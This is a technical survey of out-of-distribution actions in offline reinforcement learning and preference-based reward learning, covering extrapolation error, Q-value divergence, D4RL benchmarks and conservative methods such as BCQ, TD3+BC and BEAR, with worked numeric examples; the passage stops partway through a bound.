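# Out-of-distribution actions in offline reinforcement learning, and the use of human preferences to keep policies within the data

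## Learning from recorded trajectories and from people's comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a sequence of decisions. A number called the reward scores each step, and training adjusts the program to increase the total reward. Most reinforcement learning methods work by trial and error. Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) instead uses a fixed set of recordings, and the program doesn't attempt the real task until training is over.

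The owner of a kitchen robot may have logs of thousands of earlier runs and not want the robot to experiment with boiling soup. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar robot, which has records of one soup made from onions and meat and another made from carrots and cucumbers. It could probably learn to make an onion and carrot soup from those records, without any new cooking. The paper also gives a medical example, in which the logs are patients' treatment histories and deploying a half-trained program would be unacceptable.

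Offline RL can overestimate actions that are missing from the logs. Suppose nobody in the logs ever lifted a pot of soup by its lid. Training still produces an estimate of how well that would go, because a neural network returns a number for any input, and the number may be far too high. A robot that learned by trial and error would lift the pot by its lid, spill the soup and lower the estimate. The offline robot gets no such correction during training. If the bad estimate is the highest one available, the robot will lift the pot by its lid when it is put to use. Levine and colleagues point out that offline RL can't simply avoid such "what if" questions, because a program has to act differently from the recorded behaviour to do better than it.

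### States, actions and values

A *state* describes the situation at one moment (joint angles, the position of the pot), and an *action* is what the robot does in it. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in a run. A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 of its value. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon. It is roughly how far ahead rewards still matter, in this case ten steps.

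The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. No log contains Q-values, so the algorithm has to estimate them, and the usual way is to build each estimate out of another one. Every recorded step supplies a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The algorithm moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the *Bellman target*

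$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $a'$ is an action that the current policy would take in $s'$. In Q-learning, the best-known variant, $a'$ is whichever action has the highest estimate there, so the target becomes $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. With $r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $Q(s',a') = 10$, the target is 10. If the estimate for the next step were wrongly 20, the target would be 19, and nine tenths of the error would have moved one step back. Training a value estimate on a target that contains another value estimate goes by the name of *bootstrapping*.

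Bootstrapped estimates converge on the true Q-values when the rewards and dynamics are known exactly and every state-action pair is updated. Chen and colleagues give the standard proof, which shows that each repetition of the update shrinks the largest error by a factor of $\gamma$. A dataset allows updates only at the pairs it contains, so the error in the Q-value of any other pair (the *extrapolation error*) remains. Updates can still use these uncorrected values, because $a'$ can be any action.

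### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

The *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the recorded data. Often nobody knows exactly what it was, and it may have been a mixture of several people and a few older programs. The *support* of the data is the set of state-action pairs to which the data distribution gives non-zero probability. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) action* is one that the dataset rarely or never contains in the given state. Stirring, for example, is familiar over a pot but OOD over a chopping board. Motor commands vary continuously, so almost no exact action recurs, and in practice an action is OOD if the data contain nothing close to it.

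Unfamiliar states are a separate problem from unfamiliar actions. In the Bellman target, $s'$ always comes from a recorded step, so only $a'$ can be unfamiliar during training. Unfamiliar states appear later, when the finished policy runs and a small mistake takes it where the behaviour policy never went. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that learned from the optimal action for every recorded state and errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on states like those. Over a run of $H$ steps, the best possible guarantee on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the policy may also run during training and learn the optimal actions for the states it reaches, the guarantee grows as $H\epsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, these expressions equal 10 and 0.1. The two problems make each other worse, because an unfamiliar action can quickly lead to an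 unfamiliar state.

### Imitation, and what stitching could add

The obvious way to avoid OOD actions is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. It never needs the value of an action that nobody took, so errors in such values can't affect it. The policy can still drift into unfamiliar states, however. Plain cloning also ignores rewards, so it copies the bad runs along with the good ones.

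Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, put this into a formula. For tasks whose total reward is at most 1, they bound the gap between the cloned policy and the best one, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by

$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|\mathcal{S}|H}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded steps, $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states and $H$ the effective horizon. $C^*$ measures how much more often the best policy visits a state-action pair than the data do, at worst; it equals 1 when the data come from the best policy. More data shrink the second term and leave the first alone. The bound is crude: with $H = 100$ it is already vacuous once $C^*$ passes 1.02, because the gap cannot exceed 1 anyway. Its shape is right, though. Filming more mediocre cooks does not produce a good one. For an offline RL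 algorithm that values thinly covered actions cautiously, Kumar and colleagues obtain a bound that does go to zero as $N$ grows, provided $C^*$ is finite. They also show that at $C^* = 1$ no offline method can improve on cloning in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. The argument for offline RL is therefore strongest when the data are imperfect but still contain what the best policy would do.

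One way to improve on imperfect data is *stitching*, which combines parts of different trajectories into behaviour better than any one of them. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a map on which one recorded run goes from A to B and another from B to C. Together they give a route from A to C that no recorded run followed, though every step of it is in the support. A policy can therefore outperform every trajectory in the dataset without taking any OOD actions, and a method that forbids such actions need not merely imitate the data.

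### Comparisons in place of rewards

So far every recorded step has come with a reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to specify one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and simple attempts often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. They instead showed people two short clips and asked which was better. The recorded answer is a *preference label*. The clips lasted one or two seconds, contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair, and each experiment with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

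To get from labels to rewards, most work relies on the *Bradley-Terry model*. Let $\hat r$ be a reward function with adjustable parameters, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the totals it gives to trajectory segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. The model assumes that

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}},$$

where $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ means that the judge prefers the first segment. Totals of 3 and 2 give a probability of about 0.73; totals of 3 and 0 give about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

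Training then picks the $\hat r$ that makes the actual labels most probable, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum \big[\mu \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-\mu)\log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\big],$$

with $\mu = 1$ if the judge chose the first segment, 0 if the second, and ½ for a tie. In the example with totals 3 and 2, a label for the first segment adds 0.31 to the loss and a label for the second adds 1.31, which pushes the two totals back towards each other.

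The formula uses only the difference between the two totals. Totals of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, so labels on segments of equal length cannot determine the overall level of the rewards. A label also doesn't show which moment in a clip led the person to prefer it. People make mistakes even on easy pairs, which the formula does not allow for, so Christiano and colleagues added an assumed 10% chance of a random answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which covers the same technique applied to language models, calls the Bradley-Terry form "a useful approximation of human preferences", which seems about right.

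Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons during training, on clips of the policy's latest behaviour, and found that this kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. This isn't possible in the standard offline problem, which *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes as learning from a large set of trajectories without rewards and a much smaller set of labelled pairs of segments cut from those trajectories, with no further contact with the environment. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the trajectories provide information about the dynamics and the preferences provide information about the task. Neither source covers actions that are missing from the data, so a reward model fitted to the labels must also extrapolate to them, and an OOD action can now have a wrong reward as well as a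 wrong Q-value.

### The D4RL benchmark and its labels

Much of the evidence comes from D4RL, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues that pairs fixed datasets, typically of a million steps, with simulators. Researchers train a policy only on the dataset, then run it in the simulator to score it. Judging a policy from logs alone is difficult because it may take actions that the logs don't contain. The tasks include mazes, a robot hand and a kitchen, but preference research relies heavily on three simulated bodies, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, that must run as fast as possible without falling.

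Raw returns differ greatly between tasks, so D4RL reports a *normalised score*:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}.$$

A score of 0 is the average return of an agent that acts at random, and a score of 100 is the average return of an expert. For the running tasks, the expert is a policy trained online with the soft actor-critic algorithm. If random actions earned 20 and the expert earned 3,220, a policy that earned 1,620 would score 50, and one that earned more than the expert would score above 100.

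Three kinds of dataset are common for the running tasks. For *medium*, Fu and colleagues stopped online training early and recorded a million steps from the partly trained policy; *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts that policy at about a third of expert performance. *Medium-replay* contains everything the algorithm tried while training to that level, including its poor early attempts, and is much smaller, at roughly 100,000 to 200,000 steps in the original paper. *Medium-expert* mixes medium and expert data in equal parts, about two million steps in all. Although half of it is expert behaviour, the algorithms that Fu and colleagues tested in 2020 did about as well on it as on medium data, except on Hopper.

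D4RL includes true rewards, which preference researchers hide from the learner but can still use to make labels. For a *scripted label*, a program adds up the true reward in each of two segments and picks the one with the larger total, while a *human label* comes from a person who watches both. The human-labelled sets are small. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) gives 100 labelled pairs for most of the Hopper, Walker2d and robot-hand datasets and 500 for the medium-replay ones, with segments of 100 steps. On a medium-expert dataset, 100 pairs cover at most 20,000 of two million steps, or 1%. According to *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which reused these sets, the labellers were domain experts working to specific criteria.

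Scripted labels remain common. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used them for every dataset except Hopper's medium-replay. They are cheap and repeatable, but a scripted judge is an odd sort of person. Faced with totals of 3 and 2, it picks the 3 every time, where the Bradley-Terry model expects the other choice about one time in four. It also judges by exactly the reward that later determines the normalised score. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, cite an earlier experiment in which human and scripted labels disagreed at a high rate. Their own work is more encouraging: they collected crowdsourced labels across 30 tasks, filtered out some of the noise, and trained policies that were competitive with policies trained on well-designed manual rewards. Human labels can evidently do the job. A result that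 rests on scripted labels alone is still weaker evidence about learning from people. (D4RL has a further weakness for this purpose, since on some of its tasks a policy does nearly as well with uninformative rewards, as *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) found.)

### The main approaches and where they part

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a policy within the data when comparisons define the goal. The most direct is to fit a reward model to the labels, then use it with a conservative offline RL algorithm that avoids actions the data covers poorly or assigns them low values. Hindsight matching trains a policy without Q-values to reproduce recorded trajectories given a summary of each one, then uses the preferences to choose which summary to give the policy. Other methods train the policy on the comparisons with no separate reward model. Others ask people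 for further judgements on unfamiliar actions, or gather new data.

These approaches differ on whether the preferences contribute to the policy's performance at all, or whether most of it comes from the data restriction, which keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour that was already fairly good. They also differ on how much the data must cover. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a guarantee for learning from trajectory comparisons in which the leading error term grows with the square root of a coverage coefficient for the optimal policy. Under that result, the data need to cover only one good policy, but the recorded trajectories must still contain the pieces of its behaviour.

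## Why a policy trained on fixed data picks actions the data never covered

Actions missing from the dataset can still affect what a policy learns, because the Bellman target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, takes the maximum over every action available in $s'$. The dataset usually contains only one or two actions taken in $s'$, and the Q-network's estimates for the rest are not checked against data.

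Those estimates can do harm even if they aren't too high on average. Suppose ten unrecorded actions are all worth exactly 0, and the network's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate is about 0, but the highest, which is used in the target, is typically about 1.5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that "maximization selects the optimistic error, and bootstrapping then propagates it". If lifting a pot by its lid looks valuable, then walking up to a pot with a lid on and putting the lid on in the first place look valuable too.

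With continuous motor commands, an algorithm can't compare every action, so most methods train a second network, the *actor*, to output actions that get high values from the Q-network (the *critic*). This doesn't remove the problem. As *SMAC* (2026) explains, overestimating an unrecorded action makes the target too high, which can push the actor further towards similar bad actions.

### A value that grows out of nothing

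One state and two actions are enough to see the whole process. Every action leads back to the same state. The dataset contains only action $a$, always with reward 0. Action $b$ pays nothing either, but no record shows this. The true value of both actions is therefore 0. The Q-function has a single adjustable weight $w$, with $Q(a) = w$ and $Q(b) = 2w$, and $\gamma = 0.9$. (If this looks rigged, think of $a$ as a push with force 1 and $b$ as a push with force 2, and of a network whose estimates are proportional to force.)

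If $w$ starts at 0.1, the target for $a$ is $0 + 0.9 \times \max(0.1, 0.2) = 0.18$. Refitting $Q(a)$ sets $w$ to 0.18, which also raises $Q(b)$ to 0.36. The next two refits set $w$ to 0.324 and about 0.583. Each refit multiplies $w$ by 1.8, so after 20 of them the estimate for $a$, which earns nothing, is about 12,700. The fitting error is zero after every refit, even as the estimate grows, because each refit matches its target exactly.

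If the target uses the value of the next action in the logs, here always $a$, instead of the maximum, it becomes $0.9w$, and $w$ shrinks from 0.1 to 0.09, then 0.081, and eventually to 0. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) train with this kind of target, called SARSA, in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*. It estimates the value of the behaviour policy and never uses the value of an unrecorded action. But $Q(b)$ remains twice $Q(a)$ as both shrink, so a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate would still pick $b$.

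In this example, the initial error must also be optimistic to grow. With $w = -0.1$, the maximum of $-0.1$ and $-0.2$ is $-0.1$, so the target is $-0.09$, and the error shrinks toward zero even with the original rule.

They also need a weight that the two actions share. If the algorithm kept a table with a separate entry for each action, $Q(b)$ would stay at its initial 0.2 and $Q(a)$ would settle at 0.18, which is wrong but stable. More generally, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) prove in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that Q-learning with a table converges to the correct values for an altered task, in which any unrecorded action ends the run and gives its initial estimate as the reward.

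Gulcehre and colleagues prove that the runaway case can occur in a small neural network. The data for their four-state task include the whole optimal path, a single step worth 1. They also include a detour to a state from which no action appears in the data, and the network's value for that state is $\beta$ times its value for the state before it. When $\gamma\beta$ exceeds 1 (it is 1.8 in the example above), gradient descent increases both values without limit. The estimate for taking the detour eventually passes 1, and the greedy policy then takes the detour instead of the optimal path. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

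Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, looked for the same effect on D4RL tasks. They compare how far an update moves the estimate for the recorded action with how far it moves the target. In the one-state example, raising $Q(a)$ by 0.1 raises $Q(b)$ by 0.2 and the target by 0.18, so the target retreats faster than the estimate approaches it. They call this *self-excitation*. For a full dataset the comparison becomes a matrix, and their theory predicts divergence when its largest eigenvalue is positive. (In the example the matrix is the single number $0.9 \times 2 - 1 = 0.8$.)

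The prediction held up well. When they varied the discount factor, the runs with a positive eigenvalue were the ones whose estimates eventually passed a million. In one run, they fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 and predicted a collapse at step 605, which is where the network broke down. Their analysis leaves out restrictions on the policy and the slowly updated copy of the Q-network that practical algorithms use to steady their targets, so it describes a less protected algorithm than most people would run.

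### Three sources of extrapolation error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, who introduced the term *extrapolation error*, attribute it to three related causes.

The example is a case of *absent data*. The dataset contains nothing similar to the state-action pair whose value the target uses, so the estimate of that value can be arbitrarily bad.

*Model bias* arises when the recorded outcomes of an action aren't representative. Suppose stirring fast spills the soup half the time, but only one of the four fast stirs in the logs did. If the state after a spill is worth 0 and the state after a clean stir is worth 10, the average value in the logs is 7.5, but the true average is 5. More records of fast stirring would fix this error, unlike absent data, where there are no records to average.

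*Training mismatch* can occur even with sufficient data. The loss weights each pair by how often it appears in the dataset, so the network fits common actions closely and may fit the new policy's actions badly. Suppose the dataset in the one-state example also includes records of $b$, each with a reward of 0, so that no action is missing. Both actions now have the target $1.8w$, but a least-squares refit cannot match this target for both, because $Q(a) = w$ and $Q(b) = 2w$. If $b$ makes up half the records, each refit multiplies $w$ by 1.08, so the estimates still grow. They shrink only when $b$ makes up more than two thirds of the records.

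For values in a table, Fujimoto and his co-authors derive an exact equation for the error, defined as the true value minus the estimated one, so an overestimate is negative. The error at a state-action pair has two parts. The local part, which arises at the pair itself, is a sum over possible next states. Each term is the true probability of that state minus the recorded one, multiplied by the reward plus the discounted estimated value of continuing from there. The other part is the discounted average error at the pairs that the policy visits next. For the fast stir, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and no immediate reward, the local part is $4.5 - 6.75 = -2.25$.

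The equation also shows that a policy's value is exact for every reward function only if the recorded probabilities match the true ones wherever the policy goes. In a deterministic task, one record of each pair is enough, so a policy that stays on recorded pairs has no extrapolation error. In a random task, matching the probabilities exactly may take infinitely many records. This condition is the basic theoretical argument for keeping a policy within the data, and it applies equally to a reward learned from comparisons.

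### An agent that failed on its twin's data

The same paper tested how bad the problem is in practice by training deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard actor-critic method at the time, on the Hopper running task. In each of three experiments, one DDPG agent collected the data and another learned from it without ever acting.

In the *final buffer* experiment, the collecting agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions to make the data diverse. The second agent then learned from all of that data. In the *imitation* experiment, a fully trained agent recorded a million steps of expert behaviour. In the *concurrent* experiment, both agents trained at the same time from a shared buffer, which stored every step the acting agent took.

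In all three experiments, the passive agent did significantly worse than the agent that collected the data. The concurrent result is the surprising one, because the two agents had the same algorithm and the same data, yet the passive agent did much worse in every trial. Its value estimates also diverged, while those of the acting agent remained stable. Fujimoto and his co-authors conclude that the differences between the two initial policies were enough to cause this. When the acting agent overvalued a movement, it tried the movement and the result went into the buffer, but neither agent tried the other movements that the passive agent overvalued.

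The other two experiments separate data quality from coverage. The final buffer was diverse, but the passive agent's value estimates were still highly unstable. The expert data were the best of the three by ordinary standards, yet the agent quickly learned to take non-expert actions, its value estimates diverged rapidly, and it failed to learn the task. Poor coverage would explain this failure, because an expert does roughly one thing in each state, so the data omit almost every alternative. Behavioural cloning, which doesn't estimate values, did best on the expert data.

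DDPG is an old algorithm, and these experiments don't show how much each of the three causes contributed. BCQ, the method the paper proposes, confines the policy to actions resembling the recorded ones, and it had stable values on the same tasks. This is some evidence that unfamiliar actions were to blame, but BCQ also makes its targets more cautious, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of restricting actions. Newer methods can fail too. Yue and colleagues trained several offline algorithms on random samples of D4RL's running datasets. With 1% of the steps, all of them scored about 50 to 150 points in total over nine tasks, or roughly 6 to 17 per task, and values diverged even in algorithms designed to prevent it.

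### Why acting corrects the error

An online learner, like the robot that tries the lid and spills the soup, collects the missing evidence by acting on its overestimate. In the one-state example, it would choose $b$ as long as $w$ stayed positive, because $2w$ would be greater than $w$, and it would record a reward of 0 each time. If it began with 100 records of $a$, then after 200 tries $b$ would make up two thirds of the records, and from there the estimates would fall. The overestimate may even be useful for a while, since it makes the learner explore. Researchers sometimes build in overestimates deliberately and call this "optimism in the face of uncertainty".

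Real online training shows the same pattern of error and recovery. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) gave an online agent's critic a much larger set of inputs that depended on the action. The agent, a simulated four-legged walker, improved overall, but its reward sometimes dropped sharply, and the drops coincided with jumps in the critic's value estimates. The researchers attribute the jumps to extrapolation on unfamiliar actions. Online, it was enough to limit the estimates until new experience corrected them.

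Extra offline training doesn't correct the error, because the records contain no outcome for $b$. In the example, it makes the error larger, since each refit multiplies the error again.

### Where extrapolation is worst

Some unrecorded actions are much riskier than others. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) sorts them by whether they fall inside the *convex hull* of the actions recorded in a state, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. With one motor, the hull is the interval from the lowest recorded command to the highest. The network can interpolate within this interval because it has data on both sides, but it has to extrapolate beyond it, where the data lie on only one side.

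Most Q-networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Far enough from the data, the output of such a network follows a straight line that continues the trend at the boundary. Suppose the recorded commands for a motor run from 0.2 to 0.6, and the estimated value rises over that range from 3 to 5. Continuing that line gives a value of 7 at full power (1.0), even if full power makes the robot fall over.

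A rising straight line is highest at the end of its range, so the actions with the highest estimates should lie near the motors' limits. To check this, the researchers trained a Q-function on D4RL data and found the action with the highest estimate in each state. The table gives the average size of the actions as a fraction of the maximum.

| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued actions | Highest-valued actions, with layer normalisation |
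|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand with a pen, cloned | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ant in a small maze, diverse | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ant in a very large maze, diverse | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

This Q-function's targets used only recorded actions, so the runaway loop could not have caused the result. Extrapolation was enough to put the maximum near the edge. Yue and colleagues had found layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, very effective against divergence, but here it made almost no difference to the choice of action. A Q-function can evidently be stable and still give its highest value to the wrong action.

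The table shows that the maximum lies systematically away from the recorded actions, in a region where the data can't confirm it. It doesn't show how good the chosen actions were, because it gives their sizes but not their true values. Strong pushes might be right for some of these tasks.

The problem gets worse with more motors, because an upward trend along any one of them can be enough to draw the policy out of the data. The data also covers a smaller share of the possible combinations of commands. If the recorded commands span 60% of each motor's range, they cover at most 22% of the combinations for three motors, and about five in a million for 24.

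The hull is only a rough guide to safety, though. Suppose the logged drivers steer sharply left or sharply right when they approach a tree. Driving straight ahead would hit the tree, but it lies inside the hull, halfway between two sensible actions, and a network that interpolates between their values will assign it a high value. *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes an action's distance from the hull from its distance to the nearest recorded action.

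### How errors accumulate over long tasks

Bootstrapping harms learning even when the data covers every action. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a combination lock, a row of states where the correct action moves the agent one state forward and the other action sends it back to the start. Two learners trained on data with uniform coverage. One used ordinary one-step targets, while the other added up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate.

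As the lock grew from 256 states to 4,096, the one-step learner's performance fell faster than the other learner's. Both learners matched their targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's Q-values were much further from the true values, and the errors increased with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. A low training error is therefore poor evidence that Q-values are right, even when the data are this complete.

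Song, Park and Lee (2026) analyse this accumulation in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*. They add random noise with mean zero and variance at most $\sigma^2$ to each update, and prove that the average squared error eventually stays below $\sigma^2/(1-\gamma^2)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this bound is about $50\sigma^2$, so a typical error is about seven times the noise in one update. That is fairly mild, because random errors partly cancel. A constant overestimate of $\epsilon$ in every update does not cancel, and builds up to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 times its original size. The factor of seven is probably too optimistic for offline Q-learning, because the theorem assumes a linear update and so leaves out the maximum, which turns random errors into consistent overestimates.

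The accumulated error can also be bounded by counting the estimates in the chain. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) assumes that each link adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, so $D$ links add at most $D\epsilon$. This suggests shortening the chain. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, do so by repeatedly splitting a recorded trajectory in half and learning the values of shorter pieces before longer ones. A route of 1,000 steps then needs about 10 levels of estimates, while one-step updates may need 1,000. They also combine the pieces along the recorded route without taking a maximum. In a controlled experiment, the method's errors grew much more slowly than those of standard updates.

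However, this yields values only for routes in the data. To find shorter routes across trajectories, Jeon and Lee add a second training objective that favours higher estimates, which brings back some of the risk. Removing either objective made performance worse. The full method averaged 64 on five of the hardest long-distance tasks in OGBench, a newer offline benchmark, up from a previous best of 55. Song and colleagues describe a similar drawback for methods that evaluate several actions as one fixed block. These methods have shorter chains, but they can miss opportunities to switch from one recorded trajectory to another in the middle of a block.

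Yang, Chen and their co-authors instead limit how much each doubtful estimate contributes to the target. They give weight $\lambda$ to the estimated value of actions near the data and weight $1-\lambda$ to a value based on recorded actions. If the two values differ by at most $e$ once training has settled, the mixing shifts the final Q-values by at most $\gamma\lambda e/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 1$, this bound is 99 for $\lambda = 1$ and 9.9 for $\lambda = 0.1$. It limits only the shift from an estimate based on recorded actions, which may itself be wrong. It also assumes an exact update for every state-action pair, which a fixed dataset can't provide.

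Limiting the damage is easier if an algorithm can tell which estimates are doubtful. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses disagreement between two Q-networks to identify them, because predictions tend to vary more where data are thin. Many algorithms already train two networks, so this check adds little computation. It is not fully reliable, however, because two networks trained on the same records can extend the same upward trend beyond the data and produce similar values that are far too high.

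## Restricting actions and lowering value estimates where data are missing

In the Bellman target $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, the reward $r$ comes from a recorded step, but the next action $a'$ may not appear in the data. This is true whether a sensor, a programmer or a model fitted to human comparisons supplied $r$. A fitted reward model may also be wrong about unrecorded actions, but the target never uses its rewards for them. Many researchers therefore treat OOD actions as a problem of value learning and apply the same solution whatever the source of the reward. In their view, a better reward model would improve $r$ but not fix the bad estimate of $Q(s',a')$.

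Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, describe a conflict between improving on the behaviour policy and staying close enough to it to estimate values reliably. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers developed three ways to handle this conflict: limiting the actions a policy may choose, lowering the value estimates of unrecorded actions, and learning values from recorded actions alone. Work from 2026 still builds on these methods.

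The one-state example is a useful test for all of these methods. The recorded push $a$ has force 1 and estimate $w$, and the unrecorded push $b$ has force 2 and estimate $2w$. Both pushes have a true value of 0, but ordinary Q-learning multiplies $w$ by 1.8 at every refit.

### Limiting the choice of actions

Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) starts from a rule for tabular values, which takes the maximum only over actions that the logs contain in $s'$. In the one-state example, the logs contain only $a$, so the target is $0.9w$ and the estimates shrink to 0, as with SARSA. But BCQ also applies the rule to the finished policy, so the policy picks $a$ even while $Q(b)$ is twice $Q(a)$.

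Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a task without randomness, this rule finds the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. That policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The proof requires a recorded action in every state that a recorded step leads to, unless the run ends there. Logs of complete trajectories meet this condition.

To learn which continuous actions are similar to recorded ones, BCQ trains a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into actions like those recorded in a given state. The model generates $n$ actions, a *perturbation network* adjusts each by at most $\Phi$ towards a higher estimated value, and BCQ picks the adjusted action with the highest Q-value. BCQ is roughly behavioural cloning when $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as $n$ and $\Phi$ grow.

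The one-state example shows that the perturbation may have to be small. If the generative model proposes force 1 and the perturbation network raises it to $1 + \Phi$, the target becomes $0.9(1+\Phi)w$. With $\Phi = 0.05$, each refit multiplies $w$ by 0.945 and the error shrinks toward zero. With $\Phi = 0.2$, the factor is 1.08 and the estimates diverge again, but more slowly.

BCQ makes its value estimates somewhat more conservative by training two Q-networks and valuing each candidate action at $\lambda$ times the lower estimate plus $(1-\lambda)$ times the higher one. If the networks give 2 and 10 and $\lambda = 0.75$, the result is 4, where a plain average would be 6. This penalises disagreement between the networks, which steers the policy towards states similar to those in the data.

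Fujimoto and his co-authors also tested BCQ on 100,000 steps of data from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ did much better than the expert, while behavioural cloning and standard deep RL both did poorly. Evidently, a policy restricted to the kinds of action in the data could still learn to choose the good ones over the bad.

Two years later Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the generative model. They took TD3, a standard online actor-critic algorithm, rescaled the state measurements, and added one term to the actor's objective:

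$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset. The Q-value term favours actions with high estimated value, and the squared-distance term keeps the actor's output close to the recorded action. The resulting algorithm, TD3+BC, differs from TD3 by one line of code in the actor update.

In the one-state example, if the actor may choose any force, it settles on $1 + \lambda w/2$. With $w = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the force is 1.05 and the next estimate falls to 0.0945. With $\lambda = 4$, the force is 1.2 and the estimate rises to 0.108, and the larger $w$ then moves the actor further from the data. Dividing $\lambda$ by the typical size of the Q-values stops the pull away from the data from growing, but someone still has to choose its strength.

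The squared-distance penalty also fails when the logs contain two different good actions for the same situation. If half the drivers steer sharply left around a tree ($-1$) and half steer sharply right ($+1$), the average penalty is smallest at 0, which steers the car straight into the tree. A generative model can propose either turn without averaging the two.

### Matching the data or staying within its support

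Suppose 90% of the cooks in the logs pour soup straight from the pot, which is worth 0 on average because they spill it, and 10% use a ladle, which is worth 10. A policy that matches this distribution uses the ladle 10% of the time and averages 1. If it may shift 20 percentage points of probability to the ladle, it averages 3 but still pours from the pot 70% of the time. A *support constraint* allows any mixture of the two recorded actions, so the policy can use the ladle every time and average 10. The constraint still rules out lifting the pot by its lid, because that action isn't in the logs.

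*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) introduced BEAR, a method based on this distinction. In its ideal form, BEAR rules out any action that the behaviour policy takes with probability below a threshold $\varepsilon$ and lets the learned policy choose freely among the rest. In the soup example, setting $\varepsilon = 0.05$ allows both actions, but setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$ rules out the ladle, so the learned policy pours every time and does worse than the cooks.

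Their analysis expresses the choice as a trade-off. For a set $\Pi$ of permitted policies, the gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible one is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}L(\Pi)\right].$$

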